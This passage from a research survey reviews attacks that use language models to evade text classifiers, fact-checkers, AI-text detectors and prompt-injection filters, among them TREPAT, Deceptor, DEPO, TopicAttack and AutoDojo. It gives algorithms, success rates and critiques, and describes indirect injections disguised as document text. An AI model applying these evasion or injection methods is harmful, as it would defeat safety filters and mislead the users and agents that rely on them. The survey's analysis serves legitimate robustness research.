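4. Discard edits that only add or only delete words, and edits that replace more than two-thirds of a piece or a third of the whole text.
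5. Apply the remaining edits to the original in different combinations until the label changes.

The third step uses the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, a method from 1974 for finding the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. Let D(i, j) be the cost of turning the first i words of the original into the first j words of the rewrite. Then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

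where c is 0 if word i of the original is the same as word j of the rewrite, and 1 if it isn't. The three options correspond to deleting a word, adding a word, and keeping or replacing one. The cheapest route through the table of costs shows which words changed, and TREPAT joins neighbouring changes into a single edit.

For example, a language model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The algorithm finds three edits:

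- "rise of" becomes "surge in";
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused";
- "discontent" becomes "unease".

The first two replace several words at once, which an attack that swaps single words can't do.

Twenty edits can be combined in more than a million ways, so TREPAT uses beam search, which follows only the most promising combinations. It keeps the five versions of the text that most reduce the probability the target assigns to the original label, adds another edit to each, and again keeps the best five. If it runs out of edits, the language model rewrites the best version so far to supply more.

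This search needs score access, which users of a social network don't normally have. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement so that platforms could test their own filters with TREPAT but attackers couldn't use it directly. To make the query budget realistic, they allowed 50 queries per text in the main experiments, since social networks are estimated to allow between 10 and 100 posts a day.

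The choice of language model made little difference. Przybyła and colleagues compared six open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the smallest did best on the two kinds of long text. They chose OLMo 7B for the main experiments because its developers are unusually open about how they built it. The instruction didn't matter much either, though asking for a style unlike the original's worked best. Informal rewrites were most effective on news and encyclopedia text, and formal ones on Twitter threads.

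The targets were classifiers that detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) news. The table shows how often each attack changed a BERT classifier's label within 50 queries. "Whole rewrites" is a simpler version of TREPAT that doesn't break the rewrites into edits.

| Texts | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random word order | TREPAT, small edits | TREPAT, whole rewrites |
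|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Twitter threads | 320 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack fails completely on news articles because it uses one query per word to rank the words before it replaces any. With 709 words and 50 queries, it runs out of queries before it finishes the ranking. Przybyła and colleagues also tested a version that skips the ranking and attacks words in random order, and it changed the classifier's decision on 11% of the articles. So part of TREPAT's lead on long texts comes from the number of queries BERT-Attack uses for ranking.

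TREPAT no longer flips the most decisions when the classifier is Gemma 2B, a newer, small language model from Google. The random version of BERT-Attack changed the classifier's decision on 27.8% of the news articles, while TREPAT changed it on 22.5% with whole rewrites and 15.0% with small edits. But TREPAT preserved the original meaning much better, with an average similarity score of at least 0.91 (out of 1), compared with 0.67 for BERT-Attack.

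These results also suggest that long texts are harder to attack when the attack is limited to 50 queries regardless of length, presumably because it can try only a small fraction of the possible changes. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment where LLM-Attack could use a query on every word. It flipped the classifier's label on long IMDB reviews about twice as often as on short film reviews. They suggest that classifiers rely more on surface clues in long texts.

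Whole rewrites change the classifier's label more often than small edits, but they are less similar to the original. On propaganda sentences, their average similarity score was 0.54, against 0.71 for small edits. The benchmark's combined score accounts for success and for similarity in meaning and spelling. Neither version of TREPAT always scores higher. Against BERT, small edits did better on propaganda and Twitter threads, while whole rewrites did better on claims and news.

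The advantage of using a large language model depends on the query budget. Przybyła and colleagues also compared TREPAT with BeamAttack, which uses beam search to replace single words with a masked model's suggestions. BeamAttack flipped none of the news articles within 50 queries, but its average combined score overtook TREPAT's when the budget rose to 250. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), Fazla, Krauter and colleagues extended the attack and reported a success rate above 99% on the same benchmark. An attacker who can make many queries therefore doesn't need a large language model, at least if the only aim is to change the label.

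Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful examples with those of the best rival attack for each task and target, 350 pairs in all. When they had a preference, they thought TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% (propaganda) to 75% (news) of pairs, and sounded more natural in 40% (claims) to 59% (news). The linguists were comparing two altered texts, so their preferences don't show how many of TREPAT's examples were valid.

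A perturbed claim can sound natural without keeping its original meaning, and vice versa. One claim was that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986. BERT-Attack changed the year to 1987, which reads well but makes the claim false. TREPAT kept the claim true but worded it clumsily, as "american 1986 american movie".

TREPAT can also damage the meaning. One text contained evidence that the San Francisco 49ers selected the football player Colin Kaepernick in the 2011 draft, followed by the claim that he starts for the team. TREPAT's version repeated the mention of the draft and dropped the team's name from the evidence. This left the claim with much less support, so the correct label may have changed.

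Przybyła and colleagues attribute such errors to the language model's tendency to make things up, but splitting the rewrites into separate changes seems at least as likely a cause. If a rewrite moves a phrase, applying only half of that change will repeat the phrase or lose it. TREPAT discards pure additions and deletions for this reason, but a replacement can cause the same errors.

The language models also tended to replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms. This is a handicap with misinformation, where such wording is common, because a euphemism doesn't fit in an angry post even if it is fluent.

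Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues combined full rewrites with word edits in *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models* (2025). In their attack, a language model first paraphrases the text. It then changes the words that most affect the target's prediction, by substituting synonyms, misspelling them or inserting neutral words beside them. They report that the attack fooled sentiment classifiers 29% to 85% more often than the best earlier methods they tested, while preserving the meaning about as well.

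### A claim to document-wide context

None of these attacks plans its changes across a whole document. TREPAT can edit a long article, but its language model receives only one piece at a time. Waghela and colleagues' experiments do not support their claim that Dynamic Contextual Perturbation, the attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, uses context across a document.

The results are strong. On IMDB, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 7.4% while changing 2.7% of the words, and its similarity scores were higher than BERT-Attack's, though a high similarity score mostly reflects how little of the text changed. Waghela and colleagues didn't compare the attack with a version that is given only one sentence at a time, which they would have needed to do to show that document context helps. They also didn't ask human readers whether the changes fitted the rest of the document.

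The comparison with BERT-Attack has another problem. The IMDB figures for BERT-Attack, including the 454 queries per review, are identical to those in the original 2020 paper, so Waghela and colleagues may have copied them instead of running the attack under their own conditions.

There is also an error in the formula that is supposed to keep the text close to the original:

L_adv = L_model + λ · L_sim

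Here L_model is the target's error, which the attack tries to raise, and L_sim is the distance between the original and altered texts, which it tries to keep small. The formula adds the two, but it should subtract L_sim, because an attack that raises the sum would favor changes that move the text further from its original meaning.

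## What changes when the language model learns from the target's answers?

Since 2024, researchers have built attacks in which the language model uses its failed rewrites to adjust the next one, as a person would when trying to get a message past a filter. In TREPAT and PromptAttack, the language model can't learn from a failed rewrite.

### An early demonstration

In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) showed the attacker model a running record of its attempts. The model edited 643 Twitter posts attacking immigrants or women to try to fool a BERT classifier that detects hate speech. The prompt contained an explanation of adversarial examples, an instruction to make small, inconspicuous edits, and a list of earlier versions with the classifier's score for each. After the model wrote a new version, a program added it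 to the list with its score. This repeated until the score fell below 0.5 or the model had made 50 updates. The posts' average score at the start was 0.79.

The attacker models were three open models of the time. GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused the task.

| Attacker model | Success, no limit on edits | Success, at most ten edits per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.5% | 76.8% |
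| OpenChat 3.5 | 96.7% | 45.4% |

OpenChat did best without a limit because it sometimes rewrote whole sentences, occasionally reversing their meaning, but it did worst with the limit. Most of the other edits changed single characters, such as swapping a letter for a similar-looking digit or putting symbols around an offensive word. These edits don't depend on context in any of its three senses.

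The attacks took four to seven updates on average, which suggests that later attempts mattered. But Struppek and colleagues didn't run a version with the scores hidden, so it's unclear whether the models learned from the scores or just benefited from several tries. The method also requires access to the scores.

### Static and Dynamic Deceptor

The two attacks that Sultana and colleagues published in November 2025 need only the target's label. The fuller one, Dynamic Deceptor, divides the work into four roles:

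1. **The reasoning model** explains why the target probably gave the text its label. For a spam message, it might point to a phrase like "limited time".
2. **The instructing model** turns this explanation into instructions for rewriting that particular text.
3. **The writing model** follows the instructions.
4. **The similarity checker** rates how close the new text is in meaning to the original, on a scale from 1 to 10.

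The attack succeeds if the target mislabels the new text and the similarity rating reaches a threshold. Otherwise the reasoning model explains what went wrong, the instructing model revises its instructions, and the writing model tries again, for up to eight rounds.

The reasoning model has no access to the target's decision process, so its explanation is a guess. That guess was probably good in the main experiments, where the same language model filled all four roles and was also the target.

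Static Deceptor drops the first two roles. The writing model gets the same instructions in every round and learns only whether its last version fooled the target and whether it was similar enough.

The texts were 100 each of spam text messages, hateful or offensive tweets, severely toxic comments and blatantly false political claims, plus 300 texts from a second spam dataset. The success rates were:

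| Texts | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

These rates are far above PromptAttack's rate of about 1% on the same texts. However, the Deceptor rewrites often soften the original message, so the rates for hate speech and toxic comments probably overstate the threat.

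Against GPT-4o, the two extra roles made a large difference only on spam text messages. They also raise the average cost per text almost fivefold, from $0.015 to $0.070. If those averages apply to spam text messages, each success costs about 14 cents with Dynamic Deceptor and 6 cents with Static Deceptor. A spammer with many interchangeable messages would do better with Static Deceptor, even though it fails more often. Dynamic Deceptor makes more sense for someone who needs one particular message to get through. On Llama-3-70B, which an attacker can run on their own hardware, compute time rises by about the same factor, from 0.025 to 0.117 GPU-hours per text.

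Static Deceptor seems to be better at disguising spam against Llama-3-70B, but Sultana and colleagues found that many of its texts were short fragments of the original message, which Llama had nonetheless rated as very similar. Llama's ratings were erratic in general, and were always either 1 to 2 or at least 6.

The choice of threshold can therefore change the results a lot. In a separate test of Dynamic Deceptor on spam text messages, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 cut the success rate against Llama from 63% to 41% but hardly changed the rate against GPT-4o.

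It's also hard to tell how much the feedback contributes. Dynamic Deceptor had a notable success rate before any feedback rounds, when it had only the first explanation of the original label. The experiments didn't include a version that made the same number of attempts without feedback.

A cruder attack did as well or better against Llama-3-70B on some of the texts. It plants a fake answer in the text for the classifier to repeat, and it uses no feedback. It succeeded on every hateful tweet and every false claim, but on only 38% of the spam text messages and 44% of the toxic comments. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on at most 5.8% of any set of texts. Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training, which taught it to put its operator's instructions above anything in the text it reads. Rewriting the message avoids this defence because the new text contains no instructions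 to ignore.

### When the attacker doesn't know the target

Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o play all four attacking roles against Llama-3-70B to simulate an attacker who doesn't know which model is behind a filter. The attacker could still submit texts and see the labels.

| Texts | GPT-4o attacks Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B attacks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 53.1% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 47.8% | 61.3% |
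| Hate speech | 93.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| False political claims | 60.9% | 100% |

Except on toxic comments, these rates are close to those of GPT-4o against itself. Sultana and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on how well the attacker model writes. But GPT-4o also checked similarity here, with a threshold of 7 instead of Llama's 6, so it may have rejected rewrites that Llama would have accepted. That seems especially likely for the false claims, where it would otherwise be surprising for a better writer to do much worse.

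They also tested transfer by giving Dynamic Deceptor's successful texts, unchanged, to other classifiers. Between 68% and 100% of the texts fooled those classifiers too, depending on the task and on which model wrote them.

These figures exclude every text that failed to fool the first classifier. GPT-4o got 51.5% of the spam text messages past that classifier, and 86.3% of those also fooled the second, so about 44% got past both. The new targets were also mostly small, older classifiers, and the one for spam mislabelled about 10% of unaltered messages. The experiment shows that texts written to fool a large model often fool a weaker one, but it provides little evidence about whether they would fool another strong one.

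### Rewriting claims for a fact-checker

The attack on fact-checkers that Bethany and colleagues published in April 2026 also needs only the target's verdict, and has ten queries per claim.

The attack uses two copies of GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim, and the other improves the first one's instructions. Let x be the claim, pₜ the instructions for attempt t, and Hₜ the record of all attempts up to t, with their results. Then

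x̃ₜ = Writer(pₜ, x)

pₜ₊₁ = Optimizer(pₜ, x, Hₜ)

A rewrite has to change the fact-checker's verdict and pass the checks on meaning and fluency. In one example, the first rewrite strayed too far from the original claim. The second kept the meaning, but the fact-checker still gave the right verdict. The third passed the checks, and the fact-checker accepted the false claim as true.

From the sixth attempt, the attack also raises the writer's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, so that it doesn't keep producing similar rewrites. Each attempt uses a query even if the rewrite fails the checks, so an attacker could save queries by running the checks first.

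The experiments used 500 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and four automated fact-checkers:

- **Verifact** searches Google and judges the evidence with GPT-4o-mini.
- **ICL** also searches Google, but uses a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.
- **Perplexity** is a commercial model that searches the web as it answers.
- **ClaimBuster** is an older system that looks for evidence by matching words.

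The table gives the success rate for the best of four older attacks, which change words or characters, and for three versions of the new attack. In the first version, the writer's instructions never change. In the second, the optimizer receives only the latest attempt, and in the third it receives all the attempts.

| Fact-checker | Accuracy before attack | Best older attack | Fixed instructions | Learns from last attempt | Learns from all attempts |
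|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 82.40% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |
| ICL | 71.20% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% |

Bethany and colleagues report a 97.02% success rate against ClaimBuster, but they count it as a wrong answer when ClaimBuster reports that it has too little information. ClaimBuster does this when it can't find a match for a claim, which often happens after rewording because it matches words. Many of the successes may therefore be cases where ClaimBuster gave no verdict, which is less useful to a propagandist than having a false claim confirmed.

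The comparison with the older attacks is uneven, as the paper acknowledges. Those attacks (TextFooler, CLARE and two others) need the target's scores, which the fact-checkers don't provide. They had to query a surrogate instead, a RoBERTa classifier trained on other political claims, so their success depended on the results transferring to the fact-checkers.

That surrogate classifies a claim by its wording alone, so a change that fools it need not disrupt a web search or the reading of evidence. The older attacks also had only ten queries each. Claims averaged 103 characters, so TextFooler would often have used all ten on ranking the words. The low rates show that the older attacks are a poor fit for this situation, but not how much better a rewrite is than a word swap when both can query the real target.

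The version with fixed instructions is a fairer comparison because it queries the same fact-checkers with the same budget. It gets up to ten attempts and uses the verdicts only to determine when to stop. It succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims against the three modern systems. Learning from all the attempts raised the success rate by 10.24 percentage points on ICL, 5.40 on Perplexity and 4.42 on Verifact. Repeated rewriting therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the full attack's success on ICL, nearly three-quarters on Perplexity and almost nine-tenths on Verifact.

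Bethany and colleagues argue that learning helps most against the most robust targets. The results only loosely support this. Perplexity was the hardest target to fool, but the attack's success rate rose about half as much against it as against ICL. Each rate comes from a single run, with a margin of error of around four points, so the gain against Verifact may be partly luck.

It is also unclear what the optimizer learns. It receives feedback on whether each rewrite passed the meaning and fluency checks and whether the fact-checker misclassified it. Some of the gain may come from producing fewer rewrites that fail the checks, which has nothing to do with the target. Withholding the fact-checker's verdicts from the optimizer, but not the check results, would separate the two effects.

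Later attempts help less. The full attack achieved 60% to 75% of its final success within four attempts, and the authors expect that more than ten attempts would add less than two points.

This work appeared in 2026, but the attacker model and the model behind Verifact both date from 2024. Newer models would presumably be better at both rewriting and fact-checking, and it's hard to guess which effect would be larger.

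### Training the attacker model

The two-agent attack starts from scratch with every claim, so anything the optimizer learns about a fact-checker while attacking one claim is lost before the next. Reinforcement learning avoids this by updating the attacker model's weights. The model generates many rewrites, a program gives each a reward, and training makes rewrites like the highest-reward ones more likely.

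Bethany and colleagues considered and rejected this approach. A yes-or-no verdict carries very little information, and training on it would take far more than ten queries.

Learning from the target's answers is more practical against detectors of AI-written text, several of which anyone can download and query without limit. The attack paraphrases an AI-written text until the detector classifies it as human. The correct label is still "AI-written", because a language model wrote the paraphrase too.

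Two systems from early 2026 train their models in different ways. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trains a small Qwen model using the detector's confidence score. *MASH* (2026) uses a much smaller model, with 0.1 billion parameters. It first teaches the model to imitate human style, then adapts it to a particular detector by training it on pairs of outputs in which one is preferred. *MASH* reports that this takes only a limited number of queries.

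A model that gets rewards only for evading the detector tends to sacrifice the meaning of the text. The usual remedy is to add a reward for similarity to the original, but someone has to decide how much weight to give it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, set a minimum level of similarity instead. (This is not the group behind LLM-Attack.) Their method, DEPO, solves the problem

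maximize E[1 − P(y)] subject to E[BERTScore(x, y)] ≥ 0.85

where x is the original text, y is the rewrite, P(y) is the detector's probability that y is AI-written, and E is the average over many texts and rewrites. A further penalty stops the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before training. Each training step works as follows:

1. The attacker model writes eight rewrites of a text.
2. The program scores each one for evasion and for similarity.
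3. It compares each score with the average for the eight, measured in standard deviations. This gives an evasion advantage A_det and a similarity advantage A_sem.
4. It combines them as A = A_det + λ · A_sem, and makes rewrites with a high A more likely.
5. It updates λ, the weight on similarity, to max(0, λ + η(0.85 − s)), where s is the average similarity of the eight rewrites and η sets the size of the adjustment.

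If the rewrites drift too far from the original, s falls below 0.85 and λ rises, so similarity counts for more in the next step. Once they are similar enough, λ falls and evasion counts for more.

The attacker model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it trained on 1,000 AI-written texts. Training took three passes with eight rewrites of each text per pass, or about 24,000 scored rewrites in total, whereas the attack on fact-checkers used ten queries per claim. After training, the model writes one rewrite per text and doesn't need to query the detector.

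The table shows how 1,600 new texts fared against MAGE, the detector that supplied the rewards.

| How the text was rewritten | Share judged human | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 0.7% | – |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 3.0% | 0.854 |
| Paraphrase selected using the detector's scores | 9.4% | 0.826 |
| DEPO | 72.5% | 0.857 |
| Trained for evasion only | 89.5% | 0.798 |

Rewriting without learning achieves almost none of the attack's success against the detector, although it achieved most of it against fact-checkers. This is probably because a language model's paraphrase still reads like a language model's writing, which the detector is built to recognize. Fact-checkers don't classify text by its style, but changes in wording can interfere with their search for evidence.

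The similarity limit applies to the average, so individual rewrites can fall well below it. The result also depends heavily on the limit. In a smaller test, the detector gave the rewrites an average probability of being human-written of 0.87 with a limit of 0.80, 0.71 with a limit of 0.85, and 0.02 with a limit of 0.90. Ordinary paraphrases have a similarity score of about 0.85, so a limit of 0.90 leaves the model little room to reword.

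Wang and colleagues also tested the rewrites on four detectors that had played no part in the training:

| Detector | Not rewritten | Ordinary paraphrase | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

DEPO accounts for only part of the 92% and 91%, because these detectors already missed about half of the AI-written texts when they were unaltered and three-quarters after an ordinary paraphrase. DEPO gained 10 to 18 points over that paraphrase on the unfamiliar detectors and about 70 on the one it had trained against.

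Most of what the model learns seems to be specific to one detector. A second model, trained on RADAR's scores and a different set of texts, fooled RADAR 95% of the time but MAGE only 19%.

Wang and colleagues trained a detector on peer reviews of scientific papers, and it was more robust than its error rate suggests. Paraphrasing by DEPO raised the share of AI-written reviews it missed from 3% to 41%, but it still scored AI-written reviews higher than human ones about 99% of the time. The paraphrased reviews got lower scores than the originals, but their scores barely overlapped with those of human reviews, so a lower cut-off would have caught most of the paraphrased reviews.

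### Use outside the laboratory

Companies already sell tools that rewrite text to evade AI detectors. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, studied 19 "humanizers" and paraphrasing tools and found that many detectors miss the text these tools produce. The three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, so they have an interest in the problem. In 2025, Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, added a feature to detect humanized text (THE Journal, *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools*, 2025). Neither source shows whether the tools learn from detectors' answers, as DEPO does, or just paraphrase.

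There is less evidence from criminals, and the best-documented cases involve code instead of prose. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company blocked a phishing campaign that sent out an SVG file disguised as a PDF. SVG is an image format that can contain programs. The file's code began with an invisible business dashboard with chart bars and month labels. The attackers had encoded the malicious part as a long string of words like "revenue" and "shares", which a script turned back into instructions.

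The business vocabulary works as camouflage because it looks normal in a business file. But the evidence that AI wrote the code is indirect. Microsoft asked its own AI security assistant, which assessed the code as too wordy and elaborate for a person to have written from scratch. The campaign was small, and Microsoft's filter stopped it using other clues, such as emails with the same address as sender and recipient. Nothing in the report suggests that the attackers tested versions against a filter and revised them.

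Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two more relevant programs. FRUITSHELL, which criminals have used in real operations, contains prewritten text meant to mislead security tools that rely on language models. PROMPTFLUX prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code to evade antivirus software, and one version does this every hour. Google considers PROMPTFLUX experimental because some of its features were switched off and it couldn't yet break into a device.

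As Google describes it, PROMPTFLUX doesn't give Gemini feedback on whether the previous version was caught. But Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's researchers saw the malware's author upload updated versions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, probably to find out how well they escaped detection. If so, this is close to the feedback loop in the laboratory attacks, except that a person read the results.

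## How is added text fitted to the document around it?

Most of the attacks described so far change the original text. An attacker can also leave that text as it is and add a passage. The passage must not change the correct answer, and it must look as if it belongs there.

### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with fixed rules. Their targets were models that answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a few words from it. The attack, AddSent, puts a sentence at the end of the paragraph that looks like an answer to the question but isn't one. It has four steps:

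1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing words with their opposites and names or numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
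4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

The attack can produce up to five versions of the added sentence, and it keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the right one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

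People did much better. Their score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but part of that drop comes from keeping the worst of several results. With one sentence chosen at random, they scored 89.2.

TextFooler works because classifiers react to word changes that don't affect the meaning, while AddSent works because models overlook changes that do, such as NBC in place of ABC.

Jia and Liang also tried adding ten words with no regard for grammar, chosen by a search that uses the model's probabilities. This gibberish lowered scores more than AddSent's readable sentences did, but mostly for the model it was made for. It cut one model's score to 4.8, but a version combining several copies of the same model still scored 46.4. AddSent's sentences transferred better, and the same two models scored 34.3 and 37.4 on them.

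AddSent bases its added sentence on the question and makes little use of the paragraph. It always puts the sentence last and takes the fake answers from a short list. A model trained on such sentences scored 70.4 against AddSent, but only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the beginning and changed the fake answers. The model seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varied both the position and the fake answers in the training examples.

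### Passages that blend into a review

Roa and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, had a language model write the added passage. Their attack on sentiment classifiers needs score access, and it builds the passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. The language model proposes likely next tokens.
2. A program adds each candidate to the passage and submits the review and passage to the classifier.
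3. The program keeps the token that most increases the classifier's error, and repeats the process until the passage is 50 tokens long.

With 20 candidates per token, this takes 1,000 queries per review.

In the better-disguised versions, the added passage is a chat model's paraphrase of the review. For example, one review praised an old Errol Flynn film. The added paraphrase praised Flynn's acting and the "breathtaking" ending, but it changed the classifier's label to negative.

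The target was distilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, tested on 500 positive and 500 negative IMDB reviews. Each cell below gives the figure for positive reviews, then for negative ones. The last two columns cover only the passages that changed the label.

| How the passage was written | Success rate | Average perplexity | Kept the review's sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, review as context, 20 candidates | 89% / 92% | 3,073,529 / 530,147 | 24% / 1% |
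| Neural Chat 7B, paraphrase, 20 candidates | 80% / 85% | 1,501 / 407 | 46% / 2% |
| Neural Chat 7B, paraphrase, likely tokens only | 16% / 45% | 294 / 187 | 44% / 14% |
| Llama 2 13B, paraphrase, likely tokens only | 4% / 17% | 61 / 49 | 65% / 18% |

The highest perplexity of any unaltered review was 1,184, so the passages in the first row are mostly gibberish. Restricting the model to likely tokens makes the text readable but makes the attack much less successful.

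The sentiment figures come from VADER, a rule-based tool, and include passages it rated neutral. The attack changed the label and kept the sentiment for only about 7% of positive reviews and 6% of negative ones (the sentiment figures multiplied by the success rates in the third row). Most of the passages that succeeded on negative reviews were positive, so the reviewer would seem to change their mind in the last few lines.

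A further version lets the attacker choose how much fluency to give up. It uses beam search, as TREPAT does, and ranks the passages by

Score = α · L + (1 − α) · (1/T) Σ log P(pᵢ | p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁, c)

where L is the classifier's error, T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that the language model gives to token pᵢ after the earlier tokens and the context c. The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, which would reward unlikely text. This is probably a misprint, because perplexity rose with α, as it should under the formula above.

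None of these measures shows whether the passage fits the review. A paraphrase stays on topic, but a review that repeats everything looks odd. The study didn't include a test with readers.

### Instructions planted in a document

When the target is an agent, the added passage can be an indirect prompt injection, like the false charge on the electricity bill. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argue that systems that retrieve documents blur the line between data and instructions, because a language model may follow an instruction wherever it appears. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page that a search will find, in an email, or in text that a user copies and pastes.

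The added text can be hidden from human readers. Greshake and colleagues used invisible text on a web page to control the Bing Chat assistant in Microsoft's browser. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gives examples from real websites, including instructions in code comments and image descriptions, and hidden text promoting a job candidate.

Hidden text doesn't need to look natural to a person, but a filter that scans the agent's input can still detect it. A passage that resembles its surroundings is harder for the filter to detect and harder for researchers to find. The study of real websites searched for known signs of injection, so it probably missed many passages that blend in.

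A filter may not be able to identify an injection from the text alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to an address. The agent should treat the instruction as content if the user asked for a summary, but it is legitimate if the user asked the agent to follow the document.

They call an injection "on-topic" if it interferes with the user's own task, for example by making the agent report the wrong total for an invoice. In November 2026, they tested this on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, using 40 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks with material that an attacker has tampered with. None of the original attacks succeeded. Another model then rewrote the attacks to be on-topic, to take effect only under a stated condition, and to alter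 only the content of the agent's actions. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Because the rewrites combined all three changes, it's unclear how much staying on topic contributed.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how surrounding text affects two filters. ProtectAI's detector gave a set of instructions an average attack probability of 0.600 in 600 characters of neutral padding, but 0.007 in a coherent document of the same length. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 gave scores near zero in both cases. The results show that an ordinary document can hide instructions from some filters. The instructions were the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether tailoring them to the document hides them better.

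Biswas also had a language model rephrase 91 injections as ordinary document text, writing four versions of each and keeping, for each filter, the one it scored as least suspicious. Prompt Guard 2 then missed 98.9% of them, up from 59.3%, and ProtectAI's detector missed 86.8%, up from 64.8%. But the rewrites worked less often. The original injections succeeded 38.5% of the time against a small Qwen model, while the versions chosen to evade the two filters succeeded 15.4% and 19.8% of the time.

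About 15% of the rewrites both evaded Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and the figure for ProtectAI's detector was about 16%. If the filters miss working injections as often as other injections, the figures for the originals would be about 23% and 25%. The disguise may therefore have weakened the attack overall. The program chose the rewrites by the filter's score alone, without checking whether the agent would still follow them.

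### Changing the subject gradually

An instruction about coffee stands out on a page about a city. *TopicAttack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) leads up to the instruction with an invented conversation, written by a language model, that moves step by step from the page's subject to the attacker's. The attacker can read the page but doesn't know the user's request, so the conversation starts from the page's subject, assuming the request is related to the page.

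TopicAttack succeeded every time against an undefended GPT-4.1 chatbot, but an older attack succeeded 98% of the time. The difference was much larger when the chatbot had a defence. When the system repeated the user's request after the document, TopicAttack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 16% for the best older attack. When the system marked the document as data, the rates were 99% and 27%.

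Chen and colleagues found that the transition lowered the perplexity of the planted instruction. But TopicAttack also includes a reminder to keep following that instruction, which accounts for much of its success. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, with the user's request repeated after the document, removing the reminder cut the success rate from 73% to 47%. The best older attack reached 38%, so the reminder accounted for about three-quarters of TopicAttack's lead over it.

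The passage is also tailored to the model more than to the surrounding document. A person would probably notice a made-up conversation at the end of an encyclopedia article.

### AutoDojo

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, have a language model fit injections to a page using feedback from the agent. AutoDojo is a test for defences. Many benchmarks use a static attack, with the same injections every time, so a filter can do well by recognizing their wording. AutoDojo writes new injections for each defended agent, using rewriting with feedback much like the attacks on classifiers:

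1. A program tries existing injections, including ones from TopicAttack, and ranks them by how often they succeed.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments, examines the five best attempts and the page. It suggests why some worked and what kind of defence the agent might have.
3. The model writes a new candidate. It can revise a good attempt, combine two, or try another style, such as an entry laid out like the rest of the document.
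4. The program plants the candidate, counts its successes and adds it to the ranked list.

The last three steps repeat six times. The attacker can't see the agent's reasoning or the filter's scores. The score of a candidate x is

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c]

where the sum runs over the user requests c that lead the agent to read the page, and the term in brackets counts as 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The same text therefore has to work for different requests.

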